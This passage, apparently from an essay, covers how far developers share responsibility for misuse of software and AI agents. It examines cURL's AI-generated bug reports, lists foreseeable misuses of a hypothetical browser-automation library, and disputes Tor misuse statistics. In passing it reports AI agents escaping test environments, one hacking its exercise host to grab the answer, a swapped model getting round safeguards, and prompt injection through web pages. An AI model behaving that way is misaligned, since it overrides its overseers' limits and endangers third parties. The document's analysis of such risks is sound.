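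Seumas Miller, writing in Rappert and Selgelid's volume, proposes a "no means to harm" principle: people should not foreseeably give others the means to intentionally do great harm, even if the providers don't want that harm to happen. The principle assumes that the recipients will do great harm if they get the chance, and other considerations can override it, as when a state gives its police guns. Miller also reserves the term "dual use" for things that give people a new way of harming others or greatly increase the harm they can do. Keyboards do neither, so their makers are not at fault on this account. Petty fraud and spam are not great harms, so the principle applies mainly to powerful tools such as software for breaking into computer systems.

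### Forge on the duty to look ahead

Requiring developers to anticipate strangers' crimes may seem unfair, since most people don't have to, but John Forge, in the same volume, explains such duties through roles. If a train leaves with a carriage door open and somebody falls out, the guard is to blame because checking the doors is the guard's job, but a passenger who failed to notice the door is not. In Forge's view, people deserve blame for failing to foresee a harm only if they already had a duty to look out for it.

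Forge argues that all scientists answer for what they should have foreseen, as well as for what they intended or actually foresaw, because science affects people profoundly, and not always for the better. One of Forge's examples is Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who published nuclear data shortly before the Second World War although the physicist Leo Szilard had urged him not to. The data turned out to be wrong, and German scientists apparently took no interest in them. Forge still considers publishing them irresponsible, which implies that a person can act irresponsibly even if no harm follows.

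Software also affects people profoundly, so the same reasoning covers developers, at least those whose programs reach many people. Forge holds that scientists must avoid research that can have harmful outcomes unless they can justify it, whereas research that prevents harm is only encouraged. This asymmetry comes from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who reasoned that people can avoid harming anyone but cannot help everyone equally.

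Forge accepts that providing the means to harm is not the same as harming, and that extending the prohibition on harming to toolmakers takes a further argument. For dual-use research, he suggests treating the bad use as if it were the main purpose, then citing the good use as a reason to continue, but only if the good use prevents harm.

Tor would have a strong case under this test, because hiding dissidents from the police prevents harm. The form-filling program would have a weak case, because saving clerks an hour's typing prevents very little harm. But Forge designed the test for research that could lead to weapons. If developers applied it to every tool that somebody might abuse, they could not justify publishing most software, including email programs. The test is more plausible as a standard for tools that could cause severe harm.

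### Seumas Miller on shared responsibility

Large programs usually have many authors, and none of them may feel responsible for the whole. In Seumas Miller's account of collective responsibility, people act jointly when they pursue a shared goal that none can reach alone, and each does their part on the understanding that the others will do theirs. If their joint action has a morally significant and foreseeable result, they are jointly responsible for it.

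Each contributor's share of responsibility varies. If five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies, each is fully responsible, even if no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. The many scientists who worked on the Human Genome Project each made a tiny contribution over a long period, so each has only a minimal share of responsibility. In a software project, somebody who translated the menus has a similarly small share, while the few people who decide what to release and with which safeguards have a much larger one.

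Miller thinks that another person's intervening act may reduce responsibility without necessarily removing it. He also distinguishes responsibility for a harm from responsibility for failing to take adequate precautions against it, and places many dual-use cases in the second category. This fits toolmakers well, such as the developers of an anonymity network that fraudsters use. The two groups have no shared goal, so they are not acting jointly, and the fraudsters are responsible for the fraud. The developers are jointly responsible for the precautions they took or neglected. They may have no responsibility at all if the harm was improbable, lay far in the future and depended on many other people's decisions.

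### Tracing responsibility back through a network

Miller's joint actions involve people with a common goal. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers harms that nobody aimed at, which arise from many actions that are each morally neutral. Alice intends one thing, Bob intends another, and together their actions cause a harm that neither intended. An approach to ethics that looks only at intentions will find nobody responsible. Floridi starts from the harm and works backwards:

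1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify everyone whose actions helped to cause it.
3. Treat each of them, by default, as equally and fully responsible, whatever they intended.
4. Improve the outcome by changing what they do, for example through rules, incentives or social pressure.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

Floridi calls the third step "back propagation", after the method of training a neural network by passing its error back through the connections that produced it. The step also resembles strict liability in law, under which people can be liable for damage without being at fault. The responsibility is assigned only by default, and anyone who can show that they were not involved is released from it.

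Two Dutch court cases show how responsibility can depend on how easily each party can correct a problem. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, and in 1948 the Supreme Court held that when a third joins them, all three are fully responsible, because each can easily fix the situation. Boats on the river Merwede could moor three abreast. When a fourth joined them, the court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to fix the situation. A company that runs an AI agent on its own servers is like the cyclists, since it can change or stop the agent. The author of a program that strangers downloaded years ago is more like the owners of the first three boats.

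Floridi's method is a poor fit for deliberate misuse, because fraud is not a neutral act and he still holds individuals responsible for wrongdoing. It better fits accidents with AI agents, such as when one company trains a model, a developer writes the program around it, a user gives it an ordinary job, and together they bring down a stranger's website.

#### When the software existed beforehand

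In Floridi's model, responsibility passes back only to the people in the network. Earlier decisions count as history, so the people who made them receive no share. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, argue that this sometimes assigns software developers too little responsibility. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused the interface through which Facebook gave outside programs access to its users' data.

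Wolf and colleagues link two networks together. Facebook's work produces the interface, and Cambridge Analytica's work turns it into an attempt to influence voters, so responsibility for that attempt can travel back to Facebook. They call this the Chained History model, and Floridi's original the Fixed History model. Five features help to determine which one suits a piece of software:

| Feature | Developer more likely to share responsibility | Developer less likely to share responsibility |
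|---|---|---|
| Distance from the hardware | An interface to a social network's data | A driver that operates a device |
| Risk | A program that keeps learning after release | A compiler, which translates code into a form that computers can run |
| Data | Face recognition | A calculator |
| Users | A demonstration of an attack, posted on an open website | The same demonstration, shown only to a class of security professionals |
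| Purpose | Specialised | General |

Wolf and colleagues present these as tendencies that can conflict. Tor's developers bear less responsibility because it is a general-purpose tool, but more because it handles sensitive traffic for people they don't know. An AI agent may also be general-purpose, but its developer's responsibility rises because the agent is far from the hardware, often has access to private data, and can behave in ways the developer did not expect.

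Control over users reduces a developer's responsibility when the developer uses it to keep dangerous people out, but a company that could close a fraudster's account and doesn't bears more responsibility than one that has no accounts to close.

Making a general-purpose tool doesn't permanently free its maker from responsibility for misuse. Wolf and colleagues compare developers of basic software to a firm that sells painting supplies and deserves neither praise for a customer's welcome sign nor blame for a racist one. But the firm might acquire some responsibility if one of its spray paints proved especially useful for large-scale graffiti and it did nothing to discourage that use.

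### Responsibility without foresight or control

Most accounts of moral responsibility require more than a causal contribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the usual conditions include some control over the outcome and the ability to consider the possible consequences. Floridi requires neither, but it seems unfair to hold people fully responsible for something they could not have known about or prevented.

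Floridi partly accepts this, replying that some responsibility is tragic and falls on people through bad luck. In other cases, he argues, advance notice makes up for the lack of intention: three cyclists who know that the police will fine them all can avoid riding three abreast. The purpose is to prevent harm rather than to punish. But notice helps only people who can recognise the situation in time, and a developer can't avoid a danger that nobody has discovered yet. Floridi also recognises that the approach may discourage careful people more than reckless ones, so a cautious volunteer might stop publishing software while a careless one continues. As a remedy, he considers holding people responsible in proportion to their ability to avoid the harm, which brings back much of what the usual conditions require.

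#### The swapped model

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, test this objection with a thought experiment. A toolmaker builds an AI agent for penetration testing, made up of an AI model and a scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools. The toolmaker includes the best available safeguards, such as one that stops the agent from attacking systems it has no permission to test. Later, the user replaces the model with a newer one, or its provider upgrades it. The toolmaker's work is unchanged, but the new model is capable enough to get around the safeguards. Happe and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably have anticipated either the new ability or how the model would defeat the safeguards.

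They conclude that blaming the toolmaker would backdate accountability to a time when the toolmaker could not have known or acted. The toolmaker may still have contributed causally and may still have duties that come with the role. Suppose the agent, running on the new model, strays outside the network it is testing and damages a clinic's records:

- Causal contribution: The scaffold gave the model the tools it used, so the toolmaker's work helped to cause the damage. Good safeguards don't change that fact.
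- Duty to repair: Once the toolmaker hears about the clinic, they should do what they can, such as warning other users, blocking the new model and strengthening the safeguards. The ACM's rule on unintended harm points the same way. Somebody who left the project years ago may be able to do little more than add a warning to the download page.
- Blame: The toolmaker took proper care and could not have known, so they don't deserve blame for the damage to the first clinic. If they ignore the report and the agent damages a second clinic, they do.

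The user's responsibility depends on who changed the model. Happe and colleagues hold that people who delegate a task to an agent remain responsible for its foreseeable actions, unless someone has hidden malicious instructions in the tool or the model. A user who installs a stronger model and starts an attack without retesting the safeguards is at least careless. If the provider upgrades the model without telling anyone, the provider has more to answer for, since the user changed nothing.

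The assumption that nobody could have anticipated the failure is becoming hard to defend. Happe and colleagues report that cochise, an existing prototype for automated penetration testing, improved its success rate by a factor of 16 to 25 with models from around November 2025 onwards. They also describe incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments during security evaluations and compromised other organisations' services. A developer who publishes such a tool now can't predict exactly how a future model will defeat its safeguards, but should expect that one might. It is therefore careless to let users install any model they like without at least telling them to test the safeguards again.

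### What raises or lowers the maker's share

A harm is foreseeable if a developer could have predicted its general kind, even without the details. Developers who claim that nobody can predict how people will use a general-purpose tool often list its likely uses when they announce it. Forge makes a similar point about scientists, who describe the applications they hope for in funding proposals and could just as well describe harmful ones.

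A developer loses most control over a free download once it is released, but a company that runs an online service can keep correcting its mistakes, so its responsibility lasts as long as the service runs.

A toolmaker's closeness to a harm depends on how many other people's decisions, and how much of their work, come between the tool and the victim. Wolf and colleagues point out that when one program becomes part of a second, and the second part of a third, the original author finds it harder to predict the eventual users. Someone who writes a general library for reading web pages is far from a fraud that depends on it, while someone who adds a ready-made template for imitating a bank's messages is very close, even though a stranger still has to send them.

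Profiting from misuse doesn't change the harm a tool causes, but it affects the maker's blame and duty to repair that harm. A company that charges fraudsters the same monthly fee as everyone else gains a little from them by accident. If it finds out and keeps the money, it has a stronger obligation to the victims than a volunteer who earned nothing. The prospect of profit can also distort a maker's judgment. Seumas Miller warns that a firm may give its commercial interests too much weight when deciding whether to go ahead with risky work, especially if it expects a competitor to be less scrupulous.

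A maker's responsibility for misuse can grow with what the maker knows, even if the tool stays the same. A maker who knows that some users commit fraud should take general precautions, and one who learns that a particular account belongs to a fraudster should act against that account. Avoiding the knowledge doesn't reduce this responsibility, because a careful maker would have looked. Tor's developers have a good reason not to monitor individuals, since watching criminals would also expose journalists and dissidents, but a company that deletes complaints unread so that it can claim ignorance does not.

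## Listing the ways a tool could be misused, and at what scale

If developers share responsibility for misuse that a careful person would have foreseen, they need to look for possible misuses before release and write them down.

A list of possible misuses can easily be true but useless. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that people who build AI for civilian purposes bear some responsibility for its use in conflict, even if they never wanted it, because that use is reasonably foreseeable.

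Trusilo and Danks expect civilian AI to be used in fighting, in support work such as logistics, and in hostile acts short of war, such as disinformation campaigns. They add that a civilian system may become a lawful target if armies come to depend on it. Ukraine has already used Clearview AI's commercial face-recognition software to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. Palantir has demonstrated a battlefield assistant that runs on an openly published language model from EleutherAI, and Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war.

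They also argue that AI differs from earlier civilian technologies with military uses because it enhances nearly every other technology. Aircraft technology lets a missile fly, but AI can also help design the missile, combine data from its sensors and coordinate the strike.

This is good evidence that military use is foreseeable, but it is just as foreseeable for a translation program as for a route planner, and some military uses, such as identifying the dead, are hardly harmful. "Military use" is therefore too vague to act on. Developers need entries that specify who would get hurt and roughly how many.

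### From abilities to entries

A developer can build such a list in four steps:

1. Describe what the tool can do, leaving out what it is for. "Helps website owners test their pages" brings only welcome uses to mind. "Types any text into any web form, thousands of times an hour" describes the same program and makes spam hard to overlook.
2. Name the people who might want that ability. Criminals belong here, but so do jealous partners, governments, pushy salespeople and people in a hurry who mean no harm.
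3. Write each misuse as an actor, an act, a victim and a number. "Spam" becomes "a seller of fake medicines posts adverts on 10,000 hobby forums, and volunteer moderators have to delete them". If the developer can't name a victim, the entry may not describe a harm at all. The number can be a rough guess, since it only has to separate ten victims from ten thousand.
4. Mark each misuse as newly possible or only cheaper. It is newly possible if the actor had no other realistic way to do it, and only cheaper if they could have done it with more time, money or effort.

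Most entries will probably be in the "only cheaper" group, even for advanced AI. Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mainly used language models to speed up existing work, such as gathering information and writing fraudulent messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack. Even the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself, in July 2026, was a familiar crime that needed less human labour. Making an existing misuse easier can still do more harm than enabling a new one. People could always post adverts on forums by hand, but few forums would need moderators if nobody could automate the posting.

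Developers can test the fourth step. Trusilo and Danks propose giving an AI system to a panel of non-experts, such as college students, and comparing their performance with that of experts, such as experienced military commanders. If the students come close, the system may be supplying much of the expertise. But bright students might have done nearly as well with a search engine, so the test also needs a panel of students who work without the system. For AI agents, Happe and colleagues recommend testing with at least two models, which helps separate what the toolmaker's program adds from what the model can already do.

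### Judging the scale

Two misuses with the same number of victims can differ greatly in how fast they spread and how much damage they leave. Developers can judge these differences better by answering five separate questions about each misuse than by giving it a single rating.

The developer should estimate what each misuse would cost the misuser and the victim. If one more attempt costs the misuser almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success makes it worthwhile. Happe and colleagues cite research on attackers who try to slip new security holes into software through malicious bug reports and fixes. In that research, attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defences detected only around 62% of attempts.

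**How much skill does it take?** Righetti and Boulanin, writing in IEEE Spectrum, think open robotics is more likely to be misused than nuclear or biological research, because people with little money or technical background can build robots for fighting. Happe and colleagues write that security professionals used to learn ethics along with their technical skills, so people who skip that training also miss the ethics. Those lessons might have stopped a curious teenager, though not a determined criminal.

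Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies of a tool there will be, because other programmers may build it into their own products. The number of copies also differs from the number of victims, since one copy of a bulk-messaging program can reach a million people, while each copy of a program for secretly tracking a partner might harm only one.

**How fast does the harm happen?** A fast misuse can finish before anyone notices. Trusilo and Danks mention a drug-discovery company whose own AI model designed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Somebody would still have to make the molecules, so the slowest step limits how fast the harm can happen. For spam or online fraud, software may perform nearly every step, and there may be no slow one.

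Developers should consider whether the harm from each misuse can be undone, as when moderators delete an advert, or is permanent, as when a medical record leaks. They should also consider whether they could reverse the release itself, which is rarely possible for a free download.

### The cURL project: harm without malice

cURL is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, puts it at perhaps thirty billion installations in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). From 2019 the project paid rewards to people who reported security flaws, and over the years about 15% of reports described real ones. According to Happe and colleagues, that share fell to about 5% in 2025, while the number of reports reached a record. Many reports described flaws that an AI model had invented. At 15%, the maintainers had to read about seven reports to find one real vulnerability,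 and at 5% they had to read twenty.

Nobody had to wish cURL harm for this to happen. Someone hoping for a reward, or just trying to help, could generate a plausible report in seconds, and experts might then spend hours or days checking it. The project stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

Better AI then solved the quality problem but made the overload worse. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. The project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, a break that Stenberg called the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In October he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, but his weekly mail of 24 October 2026 describes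 about ten new reports a day. His slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) put the work at hours to days per issue, with good reports taking longer. At three hours each, ten reports a day would take thirty hours, or about four people's full working days.

The effects also reached cURL's users. On 26 October the project began handling reports of minor flaws in public so more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

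In November, one email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that the curl project had asked to join, listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the share confirmed. In all, 41 of the 45 were real problems, though often ones that no user had run into. The pressure then eased a little, and in his weekly mail of 21 November 2026 Stenberg counted eight new reports that week, none of them confirmed.

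The reports do improve cURL, and attackers with the same AI tools might otherwise have found the flaws first. But a developer of code-scanning AI who listed only criminals would have missed the burden on maintainers. The list also needed an entry such as "well-meaning researchers send accurate reports to a small team, ten a day". The developer could have spotted this problem by answering the questions on cost and speed, since each report takes seconds to produce and hours to check. More accurate reports would still take much longer to check than to produce.

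### Why AI agents are harder to foresee

Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents for breaking into computer systems differ from older security tools in three ways.

The actions of AI agents are unpredictable. Nessus, a program that scans systems for known weaknesses, produces much the same result each time, but an agent may act differently on two attempts at the same job and may make up the reasons it gives afterwards. A safety review before release therefore can't cover everything the agent will do, and an investigation after an accident may not establish why it happened.

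The impact of AI agents for security testing is open-ended. Someone who writes an attack on one flaw in one product can warn the manufacturer and wait for a repair before publishing. Building an agent is more like teaching students to test systems in general, so there is no particular manufacturer to warn. Other people can also redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent that was supposed to solve a hacking exercise broke into the system running the exercise and took the answer.

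The number and skill of an agent's users are unknown, because users only have to give it a goal in plain language and can pay by usage.

Each of these properties has precedents. Fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs, make unpredictable discoveries, but they need specialised infrastructure and only produce a list of faults. A Nessus scan could be catastrophic in a power plant, but few people can access a plant's network. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, opened hacking to more people, but the collection is limited and the user chooses the target. In each case, one limit compensated for the absence of another. Happe and colleagues conclude that agents are the first class of hacking tool to lack all of these limits at once.

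This description is persuasive for an agent that anyone can download and run with any model. It is less accurate for one that runs on a company's servers, where the company can restrict users and connections. The details of a harm are also harder to predict than its general kind, and a developer needs to foresee only the general kind.

Developers of agents should base their lists on what the agent can reach. If it has the password to a user's email, the list should cover the kinds of harm somebody could do with that account, even if some of the steps look unlikely. Happe and colleagues also want toolmakers to publish which actions their program is designed to refuse, which it can't reliably refuse because the model is unpredictable, and what others could do by modifying it.

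### An invented example

Suppose a developer writes Tabhand, a library for controlling web browsers. It can open and read pages, fill in forms, press buttons, stay logged in to accounts and run twenty browsers at once on a laptop. An optional AI mode accepts a goal in plain language and works out the steps. The developer wants to help website testers and office clerks.

The table contains some of the entries that the procedure might produce. The numbers are the developer's guesses for a single actor.

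| Actor | Act | Victim | Number | New or cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reseller | Buys up seats when sales open | Fans who pay more or miss out | Thousands per concert | Cheaper |
| Spammer | Posts adverts in comment sections | Moderators and readers | Tens of thousands of sites | Cheaper |
| Fraudster | Opens accounts in other people's names | The people named, and the companies | Hundreds | Cheaper |
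| Abusive former partner | Watches somebody's online activity day and night | The person watched | One | New for people who can't program |
| Student | Collects data too fast for a small site | A charity whose site goes down | A few sites | Cheaper |
| Job-seeker | Sends out applications in bulk | Employers, and applicants whose letters nobody reads | Hundreds of employers a night | Cheaper |
| Clerk | Gives the AI mode a routine task, and it deletes records | The clerk's employer and its customers | Unknown | New |

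The student, the job-seeker and the clerk mean no harm, and a developer who thought only about criminals would leave them out.

The spam entry shows how much speed matters. A person who takes three minutes to post an advert by hand can post 20 an hour. If Tabhand takes three seconds and runs twenty browsers, it can post 24,000 an hour. If moderators take one minute to remove each advert, they need 400 hours to clear what the spammer posts in one. Limiting Tabhand to one browser would reduce that to 20 hours, although a spammer could remove the limit from a freely modifiable library.

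The former partner harms only one person, and slowly, but nobody can undo months of surveillance. The AI mode matters here because it removes the need for programming skill. The five answers should stay separate because a single score for "scale" would probably put this entry at the bottom of the list.

The developer can't predict which records the AI mode might delete when the clerk uses it, but can work out the maximum number by checking which records the clerk's login can access. If the login gives access to 3,000 customer files, that clerk's use could delete at most 3,000, unless the agent finds a way into other systems.

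The number of copies is the hardest to estimate. A programmer could build Tabhand into a ticket-buying program and sell it to thousands of resellers without mentioning the library, so the developer might see one download and never learn about the customers. The table leaves out the benefits to testers and clerks because the developer has to weigh them separately.

### How foresight fails in practice

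Few developers seem to make such lists. For *Security and Privacy Software Creators' Perspectives on Unintended Consequences*, Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 people who worked on 13 products, including secure messengers, password managers, browsers and an anonymity network. They first asked open questions about possible harms, then raised topics from nine existing ethics toolkits, such as addiction, misinformation and access for disabled people.

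Most participants said their teams had no formal process for anticipating harm, and many relied on user complaints, which might come only after the damage was done. The makers of a program that detects stalking software received more complaints after adding a warning feature that may have alerted the stalker in some cases. Many participants said that no one in particular was responsible for thinking about unintended harm. Some believed their product had no negative effects because its purpose was good, and one VPN developer could not imagine any. The head of the anonymity network was more realistic and said it would be naive to think nobody used it for harm, but that it was difficult to pinpoint what those people were doing.

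Participants started with a narrow view of possible harms, and the prompts led them to consider many they had never thought about. This is a good reason to follow a written procedure instead of relying on what comes to mind. The sample is small, and most participants came from the United States or the European Union, so the study can't show how common these habits are. But participants had a motive to appear conscientious, which makes their admissions more credible.

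Recognising a danger doesn't guarantee a response to it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026), by two of the researchers behind the analysis of AI agents, examines this in 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through a database search and 19 by following citations of two influential early papers. They scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. One researcher scored all the papers, two AI models scored them separately as a check, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

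Of the 54 papers, 57% recognised that the work was dual-use, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. Reporting a newly found flaw to the people who could fix it, restricting access to the tool for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models counted as a countermeasure. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers kept the agent from causing damage during experiments, for example by confining it to an isolated system. Only two papers (4%) mentioned that better models would make their tool easier to abuse.

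The size of the gap depends on the definition. Counting general advice to defenders raises the share with countermeasures to 33%. Happe and Cito also calculated a very generous version, which counts every unreleased tool as a deliberate precaution and every laboratory safeguard as a sign that the authors recognised dual use. Even by that count, 96% recognised the danger but only 70% did something about it. The review measures what papers report, so some authors may have taken precautions they didn't mention, though unpublished advice can't help readers defend themselves.

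Happe and Cito suggest that conferences ask authors which concrete steps prevent the harm and what remaining harm they accept. USENIX Security, one of the six conferences, already requires authors to describe their countermeasures or list the risks they leave open. Developers can do the same by adding columns to the list for the response and the person responsible for it. For Tabhand's spam entry, the response might be a default speed limit, with a note that determined spammers will remove it. For the former partner, the developer may find no technical response and have to write "none". The developer then needs to record a reason for releasing the AI mode anyway and name somebody to read the complaints.

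## Measuring misuse: the disputed figures on Tor

Before release, a developer can only guess the numbers in a list like the one for Tabhand. Once a tool is in use, researchers can try to measure its misuse, as they have with Tor since at least 2013. People arguing about Tor quote percentages from 1.5% to over 80%, and most of these can be true at once because the researchers counted different things.

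### Users

Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, estimated what share of Tor users probably use the network in harmful ways. They collected data during most of 2019 at entry relays, the first relays in users' connections. These relays reveal users' IP addresses, which indicate their countries, but not the sites they visit. The researchers therefore counted people who connected to onion services as probable harmful users, reasoning that people use these services disproportionately for illicit purposes. They counted everyone who used Tor to reach the ordinary web as a probable good user.

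On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of Tor users connected to onion services. The share varied with the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses political freedom. It was about 7.8% in "free" countries, 6.7% in "partially free" ones and 4.8% in "not free" ones.

The 6.7% is an average across countries, not the share of all Tor users worldwide. Suppose 20 of one country's 100 Tor users visit onion services, and 5,000 of another's 100,000 do. The average of the two countries' shares is 12.5%, but only about 5% of their combined users visit onion services. The difference matters in practice because a cluster of small countries, including New Zealand and Liechtenstein, has few Tor users and unusually high percentages, as Lindner describes in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*

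Isabela Bagueros, the Tor Project's executive director at the time, called the assumption behind the figures flawed because many popular websites and tools offer onion services to protect privacy and get around censorship. Lindner accepts that some onion sites are harmless and that some of the ordinary web is harmful, but thinks it would be naive to deny that most onion service traffic goes to content that is bad for society. That defence relies on earlier studies of which onion services are popular, so the figure for users is only as reliable as those studies.

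The assumption can misclassify both good and bad users. A dissident who reads the BBC's onion site counts as a probable wrongdoer, while someone who uses Tor to send threats through an ordinary website counts as a probable good user.

The comparison between countries is more reliable than the percentages. If half of onion service users in every country were harmless, the figures would fall to 3.9% in free countries and 2.4% in "not free" ones, and free countries would still have the higher share. The order would reverse only if the proportion of onion service users doing harm in free countries were less than about 62% of the proportion in "not free" ones (4.8 ÷ 7.8). For example, if 90% of onion service users in "not free" countries were doing harm, the proportion in free countries would have to be below about 55%. The proportion is probably higher in free countries, since people under censorship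 have more innocent reasons to visit the onion version of a blocked news site.

### Requests

The best-known figure, over 80%, comes from Owen and Savage (2015), in *The Tor Dark Net*. To find an onion service, a visitor's software requests the service's signed notice from Tor's directory, which about 3,000 relays shared at the time. Each service published its notice to six of these relays, and the six changed every day. Owen and Savage ran 40 relays for six months in 2014 and recorded the notices and requests that reached them. They saw only a small part of the directory on any one day, but over six months a long-lived service's notices would reach their relays repeatedly.

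They observed about 80,000 services, with an average of 45,000 online at a time. During a month near the end of the study, they downloaded the text of the websites they could still reach and sorted them by hand. They didn't download images, because that could have been a crime. Drug sites were the largest category, but over 80% of the requests for the sites they classified went to child abuse sites. They put doubtful cases in the category for legal pornography, which, if anything, lowered the share for abuse.

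Tor developer Nick Mathewson objected in *Some thoughts on Hidden Services* that the number of requests doesn't measure the number of users or the amount of traffic. Tor's software makes a request when it visits a service it hasn't visited for a while, so someone who spends hours on one site makes about one request, while someone who spends a second on each of 100 sites makes about 100. Bugs in older versions of Tor also caused extra requests to unreliable sites.

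A small share of users can make a large share of requests. Suppose 10 people each make 50 requests a day while looking for abuse material, and 1,000 people each make one request a day to read an onion newspaper. The 10 are about 1% of the users but make 500 of the 1,500 requests, or a third.

If a group makes a share *r* of the requests, and each member makes *k* times as many as anyone else, the group's share of users is *r* / (*r* + *k*(1 − *r*)). If *r* is 80%, the group is 44% of onion service users when *k* is 5, and about 7% when *k* is 50. Owen and Savage had no way to find *k*, because their relays didn't reveal who made the requests. So their result is compatible with a large majority of onion service users never visiting an abuse site.

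Owen made some of these points too. In the 2014 talk that first presented the results, Owen described a request as something between a visit and a visitor, and said that the data couldn't distinguish people from machines. Child protection agencies scan abuse sites automatically, which might inflate the count. In *The Tor Dark Net*, Owen and Savage reply that these scans would account for only a tiny fraction of the requests. This is plausible, since Owen estimated that a computer scanning a site makes about one request a day, so agencies would need thousands of computers to match a few thousand daily visitors. But their reply doesn't address Mathewson's point about people who visit many sites.

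Roger Dingledine raised a different problem in a statement that Mathewson posted under the title *Tor: 80 percent of ??? percent of 1-2 percent abusive*. Most onion services exist only briefly, and nearly all the sites had gone by the time Owen looked at their content. Abuse sites may have lasted longer than others, and nobody can know how many of the requests went to sites that disappeared. Owen and Savage waited because a survey spread over six months would have given too much weight to short-lived sites, most of which were never online together. Their method gives a fair picture of the sites online at one time, but not of all the requests over six months.

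The percentage also leaves out many requests. Some of the most requested addresses belonged to botnets, networks of infected computers controlled from a central server. One botnet's operator had been arrested and its servers were gone, but the infected computers were still trying to reach them. Owen excluded these failed requests when comparing types of website, along with services such as chat that weren't websites. Both exclusions make sense for comparing websites, but including the failed requests would have lowered the share for abuse.

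Researchers can't easily repeat the study. *The darknet's smaller than we thought* (Owenson, Cortes and Lewman) describes a new version of the onion service protocol that prevents people from discovering sites by running relays. The figure of over 80% therefore describes 2014, when Tor had at most about half as many users as it has now.

### Traffic

Onion services account for a small share of Tor traffic. Dingledine put it at 1.5% in 2014, and the Tor Project estimated about 3.4% for 2015, according to *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots* (2026). These figures are old and don't separate harmful onion services from harmless ones.

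The 80% and 1.5% figures cannot be multiplied to show that about 1.2% of Tor's traffic goes to abuse sites, because the first is a share of requests and the second is a share of data. Suppose the 10 people in the example each download 2 gigabytes of video, and the 1,000 newspaper readers each load 5 megabytes. The 10 people then account for 80% of the traffic. If they only exchange links to files stored elsewhere, using 1 megabyte each, they account for 0.2%.

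People who repeat these figures often report requests as traffic. Barker, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material* that over 80% of the traffic to Tor-based websites relates to sexual abuse. They cite the journal version of Owen and Savage's study, *Empirical analysis of Tor hidden services* (2016), which counted requests. Owen and Savage's method could not have measured traffic because, as Mathewson points out, the relays that know a service's address don't carry its traffic, which goes through randomly chosen meeting points. ITPro made the opposite error in *Majority of hidden Tor site requests lead to child abuse images*, which reported Dingledine's figure of 1.5% of traffic as 1.5% of all searches.

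### Sites and addresses

Counting sites shows how much harmful material is on offer, whether or not anyone visits it. For *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (2024), Nurmi, Paju and colleagues collected text from 176,683 onion addresses between 2018 and 2023. For each year they took 10,000 addresses, removed duplicates, and used three methods to estimate what share of the remaining sites shared child sexual abuse material. They read the text of 1,000 sites, searched for telltale phrases, and trained a program to classify the sites. The estimates for 2023 ranged from 16.2% to 23.8%, with manual reading giving 22.1%. They concluded that about a fifth of onion sites share such material.

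The methods make only small errors. The phrase search correctly classified 85.4% of abuse sites and 98.6% of other sites. If 20 out of 100 sites were abuse sites, it would correctly flag about 17 and wrongly flag about one, for a total of 18 instead of 20. Some of the flagged sites host nothing themselves and only link to abuse sites.

Figures on misuse depend more on which sites researchers collect than on how they classify them. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana Portillo and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Snorkeling in dark waters*, followed links to 24,911 sites over eight months and found that 83% were copies of other sites in the collection. Two sites had more than 1,100 copies each. Of the unique sites, they classed 74.4% as dedicated to cybercrime. But they designed their search to find such sites and started from words common in criminal forums, so the figure is not an estimate for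 onion sites in general. It also covers drugs, counterfeit goods and hacking, whereas Nurmi and colleagues counted only child abuse.

Counts of addresses can mislead because an operator can copy one site to many addresses. If an abuse site has 99 addresses and a newspaper has one, 99% of the addresses lead to abuse, but only one of the two sites is abusive.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *CSAM distribution on Tor is not inevitable* reports that 44,336 unique onion services have directly hosted child sexual abuse material (CSAM) since 2017. The charity found them with Project Arachnid, its system for detecting known abuse images and sending removal notices. The true number is probably higher because the charity searched with limited resources. The figure doesn't show how many of these services exist today, because it covers several years and many of them may have been online only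 briefly.

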